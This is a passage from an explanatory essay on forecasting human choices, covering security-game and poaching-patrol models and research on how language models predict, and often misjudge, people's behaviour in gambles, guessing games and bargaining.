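Here x is the chance of a guard, R is the attacker's reward and P is the penalty, a negative number. With these weights, raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points deters an attacker about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points, however large the stakes. For a rational attacker, the same increase in the chance of a guard would matter more when there was more to lose.

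The weights came from the choices of just 33 people in ten games. Forecasts using these weights were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51 of 100 other games, compared with eight for the ordinary noisily rational model. A version with two more weights, for what the defender stood to win or lose, was consistent in 44.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared plans built on this model with others in 22 games. This table counts statistically significant differences in the defender's average result:

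| Attackers | Compared with | New model better | New model worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH with the weighted sum and a tuned m | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | Rational-attacker plan | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | MATCH | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Online workers, 24 gates | MATCH | 8 | 3 | 11 |
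| Online workers, 24 gates, weights re-estimated | MATCH | 11 | 1 | 10 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They were somewhat more rational than the online workers (the best-fitting β was 0.91, compared with 0.77), but planning for a perfectly rational attacker still worked worse against them in every game.

Much of the advantage over MATCH disappeared once MATCH used the same model of what attracts attackers. Knowing how people weigh their options evidently helps a planner both to predict their choices and to limit the damage from them. The researchers also picked games in which the plans differed noticeably, so the choice of plan would probably matter less in a typical game.

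None of this tests what happens when attackers learn. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, players didn't find out whether they had succeeded until the end, so they couldn't adjust. A real group that finds a weak point can attack it again.

### Poachers, rangers and decision trees

Poachers return to the same parks year after year, and rangers record what they find, so there are data on poachers' behaviour outside the laboratory. Early forecasting tools for patrols used behavioural models like those in the treasure game. One successor, CAPTURE, also allowed for the traps that rangers miss. *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) compared 41 models on two years of data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. It also introduced INTERCEPT, a learned predictor made of decision trees, which sort places by a series of simple questions, such as how far they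 are from a river. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reports that INTERCEPT ran faster and predicted better than CAPTURE, although it did not allow for missed traps.

Rangers then spent a month patrolling areas that INTERCEPT had picked. Kar and colleagues report that the rangers found a poached elephant and removed over a dozen snares, including some elephant snares that were still rolled up. The finds were valuable, but Xu and colleagues call the test inconclusive because it had no control group.

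Their own predictor makes an assumption about rangers rather than poachers. A snare found in a square kilometre proves that someone set it there, but finding nothing after a short walk is weak evidence that no one did. The software therefore trains several models, each ignoring "nothing found" records from places where rangers walked less than a certain distance. On past data, this raised the chance of ranking a place with recorded poaching above one without it by about ten percentage points on average. Guessing would get the order right 50% of the time.

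Xu and colleagues tested the forecasts in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They sent rangers to areas of high, medium and low predicted risk without telling them which was which. The table shows in how many of the patrolled squares, each one kilometre across, rangers found signs of poaching:

| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
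| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | None |

The differences are statistically significant in both parks, but the evidence from Srepok is stronger. In Murchison Falls, rangers walked further in the high-risk squares, perhaps guided by their own experience, and longer walks turn up more snares. In the first test there, they found poaching in one square per 12 km walked in high-risk areas and one per 6 km in low-risk areas. That comparison is biased against the high-risk areas, since a second find in the same square doesn't count. In the first Srepok test, rangers covered similar distances in all three groups, and the forecast still separated the groups clearly.

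Rangers in Srepok also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with the usual 200 or 300. It is hard to say how much of the increase was due to the forecasts, because resources and poaching both vary a good deal over time. For instance, the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016.

A forecast can also go out of date quickly. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) describes a two-day test in China in October 2017, in which rangers following a model's predictions found 22 snares. Over the next few months, 34 patrols found only seven. The rangers attributed the drop mainly to China's tougher stance on poaching that year, which the model could not have predicted. Patrols can also make a forecast outdated if poachers respond by moving elsewhere. The predictor used by Xu and colleagues partly accounts for this by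 including how much rangers patrolled each place in the previous period.

Their patrol planner also limits how far it trusts the forecast. It values a visit to each place at

$$g \, (1 - c\,\nu)$$

where g is the predicted chance of finding poaching there, ν is the uncertainty of that prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets how cautious the planner is. With c = 1, a place with a 20% chance and an uncertainty of 0.5 is worth 0.10, less than a place with a 15% chance and an uncertainty of 0.1, which is worth 0.135.

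Xu and colleagues say this increases the detection of snares by an average of 30%. They calculated that figure rather than measuring it in the field tests, and they scored the plans by the same cautious formula that the cautious plan was designed to maximise, so that plan could hardly have scored lower. It also sends fewer patrols to the places rangers know least about, so their records of those places stay thin, and poachers who notice the lack of patrols can move in. Xu and colleagues suggest that rangers could instead use the uncertainty estimates to decide where to collect more data.

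## Language models predicting human choices

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can produce a forecast of almost any choice that someone can describe in words, whereas software that schedules patrols forecasts only one kind of choice by one kind of person. Researchers already use language models as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments. Nobody writes an assumption about rationality into these models, so the only way to find out what assumptions are implicit in their forecasts is to compare the forecasts with what people do.

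### Forecasting choices between gambles

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, made this comparison with choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 choices between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each, and the data show what share of the answers went to each gamble. The researchers used the 9,831 problems in which people knew the odds and received feedback. They asked five models which gamble a person would choose. This table shows the results when the models reasoned step by step before answering:

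| Forecaster | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value | Problems in which it picked the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 78% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 97% |
| People themselves | | 0.48 | 74% |

The last column follows from the paper's error rates. In about a quarter of the problems, most people evidently preferred the gamble with the lower expected value, but GPT-4o predicted this in only 3%. The strongest models made almost exactly the same predictions as a rational-choice model, and predicted people's choices hardly better than Llama-3-70B did.

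When the models answered immediately, without reasoning, their forecasts were less rational but no closer to people's actual choices. The correlation between GPT-4-Turbo's forecasts and expected value fell to 0.41, and their correlation with people's choices fell slightly, to 0.60. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to these answers. The best fit suggested that GPT-4-Turbo usually predicted roughly rational choices, but that in a minority of cases its predictions did not take the probabilities into account at all.

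The forecasts with reasoning were also overconfident. The models gave the same answer each time they were given a problem, so each forecast was in effect 0% or 100%. If 60% of people choose a gamble, a forecast of 100% has a squared error of 0.16, while a forecast of 50% has an error of only 0.01. GPT-4o's average squared error was 0.16. The reported correlations and errors imply that forecasting 50% for every problem would have averaged about 0.05. Asking for percentages instead of a single choice reduced the error a little, but the best average was still 0.12. A planner that needed probabilities would have done better by assuming 50% every time, although that can't show which gamble people prefer.

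The wording of the question may partly explain why the models seemed to assume that people choose rationally. The researchers told the models that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which invites a calculation of expected value. When they asked GPT-4o what a monkey would choose, its answers correlated more strongly with human choices (0.63) than when they asked about men or women of various ages (0.53 to 0.55).

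The expected-value benchmark is also questionable for problems with losses. People received a tenth of their winnings as a bonus, but lost nothing if the result was negative. A gamble with equal chances of winning $20 and losing $30 has an expected value of −$5, but its average bonus is $1, whereas a certain $1 pays a bonus of 10 cents. Someone who wants the largest average bonus should gamble, but the benchmark counts this as a mistake.

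### What a choice reveals about the chooser

Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite task, inferring what someone wants from what they chose. Suppose one person takes a bag containing a single black sweet and leaves a bag with four sweets of other colours. Another takes a bag with a black sweet and three others because it is the only bag on offer. The first choice is much stronger evidence that the chooser likes black sweets. In an earlier experiment, people ranked 47 such choices by how strongly they suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Their rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes people choose rationally.

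The language models compared the choices in pairs. When GPT-4o used reasoning, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. In a version with electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87, and its ranking was closer to people's than to that of any rational model.

People therefore seem to interpret each other's choices as rational even though their own choices often aren't. This could make a language model's wrong forecasts convincing, because the reader may make the same mistake, as Google's test driver did with the bus. The sweets experiment doesn't show that people were wrong to assume rationality, because nothing about the choosers suggested a mistake.

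### Guessing two thirds of the average

In a game called Guess the Number, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Economists often describe players by how many steps they reason ahead. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, give the formula for a player who reasons k steps:

$$\text{guess}_k = 50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

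Players who don't think about the others pick at random, so their guesses average 50. A player who expects this guesses 33, a player who expects 33 guesses 22, and the next steps are 15 and 10. If everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is too, they all pick 0. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), human guesses reflect one or two steps of this reasoning.

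Suppose ten people play against a machine. Two of them guess 50, five guess 33 and three guess 22. If the machine guesses 5, the average is 30.5 and the target, two-thirds of the average, is 20.4. The people who guessed 22 win, and the machine finishes behind even those who guessed 33. If the machine guesses 21, the target is 21.3 and it wins. The guess of 5 follows from sound reasoning but a false assumption about the other players. A rational player with accurate beliefs about these ten people would guess about 21.

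Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, asked language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to play a number-guessing game against the kinds of people who had taken part in earlier experiments. They gave the models the rules and a description of their opponents. All the models except Llama generally guessed lower than people had. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes 16 such experiments. The models guessed close to 0 against people at game theory conferences and considerably higher against first-year students. HSE University, where most of the researchers work, concludes that the models often played "too smart" and lost.

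A model can guess lower than most people and still predict them correctly, because the winning number is always below the average. In one of the earlier experiments, groups of 18 students averaged 29, so the winning guess would have been about 19, lower than most of the students' guesses. The guesses near 0 are better evidence of overestimation, because professionals at economics and psychology conferences averaged 19 in groups of 18, which puts the winning guess at about 13.

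With only two players, the lower number always wins. If one guesses 0 and the other 40, the target is 13.3, which is closer to 0. A player who picks 0 therefore can't lose. The models failed to pick 0 consistently, as did 90% of students and 63% of professionals in an earlier experiment. The same models could thus overestimate how much a crowd would reason, yet reason too little themselves against a single opponent.

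### What people expect of language models

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player version for a £3 prize. The students guessed 29 on average against two other students, and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The difference came mainly from students who switched to 0 against the models. These students said they expected the models to reason well or, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

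Both models actually guessed 50, the average guess of a player who doesn't reason about the others. The students' mistake didn't hurt their results, because any guess below 50 beat two opponents at 50. It could have hurt them in a game where the best reply depended more closely on the opponents' guesses. *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?* (Di Cagno and Lin, 2025) likewise found that people overestimated AI when they competed against players who had its guidance.

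### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

Those versions of ChatGPT and Claude were already old when the study appeared. Kader and Lee found that models trained to reason took, on average, at least one or two more steps of reasoning than standard models, and often more than people did. This makes the machine's mistake in the example above more likely, because the winner in a human crowd is usually only one step ahead of the others.

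*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against records of real people playing the number game. The best of 20 models won 17% of its sessions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, both from July 2026, won 16% and 10%. These rates are hard to judge without knowing the group size, because in a group of ten equally good players each would win about 10% of the time. They also don't show whether the models lost by guessing too low.

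The models' clearer fault in *BehaviorBench* was that they predicted too little variation among people. Huang and colleagues found that, across economic games and personality questionnaires, the standard deviation of the leading general-purpose models' forecasts was only 53% to 70% of that in the human data. A model can predict the average person correctly and still underestimate how many people behave unusually. Even the best model was wrong by an average of 18 points out of 100 when it forecast a person's next move from their earlier ones.

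Part of the problem may come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Companies first train a base model to predict text, then adjust it to follow instructions, give correct answers and respond in ways people approve of. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after this adjustment by measuring the probability each model assigned to the actual responses of 208,021 people in psychology experiments. The adjusted models nearly always did worse. The average difference was small, but it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Giving the models a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference to forecasts of that person's responses.

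Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that the effect depends on the situation. They compared 120 pairs of base and adjusted models. This table counts which model in each pair had the higher correlation with people's choices:

| What people were doing | Base model better | Adjusted model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, persuading, negotiating and other repeated games | 213 | 22 |
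| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between gambles | 28 | 62 |

The adjusted models also predicted better in the first round of bargaining, before the players had any history with each other. From the second round on, the base models did better in 82 comparisons and the adjusted models in 4. Shapira and colleagues suggest that adjustment makes models predict behaviour that people approve of, whereas in repeated games people also bluff and retaliate.

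The result for gambles seems to conflict with that of Binz and colleagues, who found adjusted models worse in every type of experiment. However, the gambles study scored models by correlation, which doesn't penalise a forecast for being too certain, while Binz and colleagues used the probability the models gave to individual responses, which does. Binz and colleagues still found that excessive certainty couldn't explain their whole result.

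Adjusted models do not always predict textbook rationality. In the games played once, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.41 with the game-theory solution, compared with 0.28 for base models and 0.62 for people's actual choices. By this measure, the models predicted less textbook play than there was.

Recent models also don't choose like perfectly rational people when they stand in for humans. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between standard and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product after cues such as a mention of a well-earned treat as it was after phrases about practical needs. Such cues push people in the same direction. According to the theory of human choice used in the study, they should also make people care less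 about price and more about quality. Both changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue that the researchers could analyse. A shop that tested its advertising on simulated customers might therefore be right that a slogan sells expensive jam, but misjudge how many customers it would lose by raising the price.

These results suggest that the finding about gambles is too simple a description of newer models. Training to reason seems to push them towards textbook answers, but their errors now include too little variety, missed retaliation and odd responses to prices. None of these errors is just a matter of assuming that people are too rational.

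### Models fitted to human choices

Engineers can train a language model on records of people's choices to predict what people will do. Centaur (2025) is a language model that researchers trained further to predict the responses in Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text, with about 60,000 participants. Unlike learned predictors of traffic, it can process the instructions for an experiment that was not in its training data. Binz and colleagues tested it on new tasks and found an average improvement of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). Further training can therefore make a language model more human-like, although it can also make one less so.

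Centaur did less well on the economic games and questionnaires in *BehaviorBench*, which are further from its training data. It ranked second of the 20 models at matching the spread of responses across a population, but 18th at predicting individuals. It correctly filled in one missing answer from a person's questionnaire 36% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 5. Centaur also won only 4% of its number-guessing sessions, but this is a weak criticism because a model that plays like an ordinary person shouldn't be expected to beat people.

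A deeper objection is that accurate forecasts don't show why people choose as they do. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues this about language models in general. The difference between prediction and explanation matters in practice when conditions change, since learned predictors tend to fail then.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two general-purpose models on a wider range of data, about 650,000 examples from games, questionnaires and research papers. Forecasts of how a population would respond improved by 46% to 63%, but forecasts for individuals improved by only 4% to 12%. The people in the tests were not in the training data, but most of the games and questions were, so the gains could be smaller for new games and questions.

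Hybrid models combine psychological theory with machine learning. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) presents one called BEAST-GB. It starts from a theory in which people weigh expected value together with a few outcomes they imagine. For each pair of gambles, it uses the theory to calculate quantities such as how attractive each gamble should feel, then passes them to a program that combines many small decision trees. The trees learn where the theory is unreliable and correct its predictions there. BEAST-GB won a competition to predict choices between gambles, outperformed neural networks trained on large data sets, and predicted well in experiments it hadn't trained on.

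Those experiments used gambles with stated payoffs, so they are a much narrower test than Centaur's. Prospect theory cannot predict what a pedestrian or someone bargaining over a salary will do until an engineer describes the situation as a set of payoffs and probabilities. Centaur can at least produce a forecast from a description in words. For gambles, though, even the two-parameter version of prospect theory predicted choices nearly as well as methods built on language models.

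### Where wrong forecasts could do harm

The errors in these studies are real, but none of the studies records harm to anyone outside an experiment. The following cases are conjecture, and any numbers in them without a named source are invented.

The evidence is most direct for negotiation, where adjusted models predicted people's replies in repeated bargaining worse than their base versions did. Suppose a company's software is negotiating with a customer over how to split $100 and can offer the customer $10 or $40. It forecasts that people accept these offers 95% and 98% of the time, because either is better than nothing. Offering $10 then seems to earn the company $85.50 on average, against $58.80 for offering $40. If only 30% of people really accept $10 and 90% accept $40, the low offer earns the company an average of $27 instead of $54. The customer loses even more, averaging $3 instead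 of $36. Refusing $10 can be rational, because someone who expects to deal with the company again may want a reputation for refusing bad offers.

In policy simulation, the lack of variety may do more harm than an error about the average. Suppose a government wants to know how many households would face costs more than two standard deviations above the average under a new charge. If costs follow a bell curve, the true share is about one household in 44. A simulation with the right average but only 60% of the real spread, which is typical of the models in *BehaviorBench*, would predict about one in 2,300. Officials might then decide against a hardship fund, leaving the households that needed it without help. Both Liu and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues warn against relying on such simulations, but neither study tests a policy.

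Advice can go wrong when an assistant mistakes an error for a preference. Suppose a woman pays $30 to insure her phone against a 5% chance of needing a $400 repair, an expected cost of $20. An assistant that assumes she is rational may conclude that she couldn't easily afford the repair, and recommend insurance for her other belongings too. That is good advice if the conclusion is right, but if she overestimated the chance of breaking the phone, the assistant will help her repeat the mistake. It could avoid this by asking her why she bought the insurance.

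A more accurate forecast can be worse for the person it concerns. An insurer that knew a customer overestimated small risks, for example, could charge her more.
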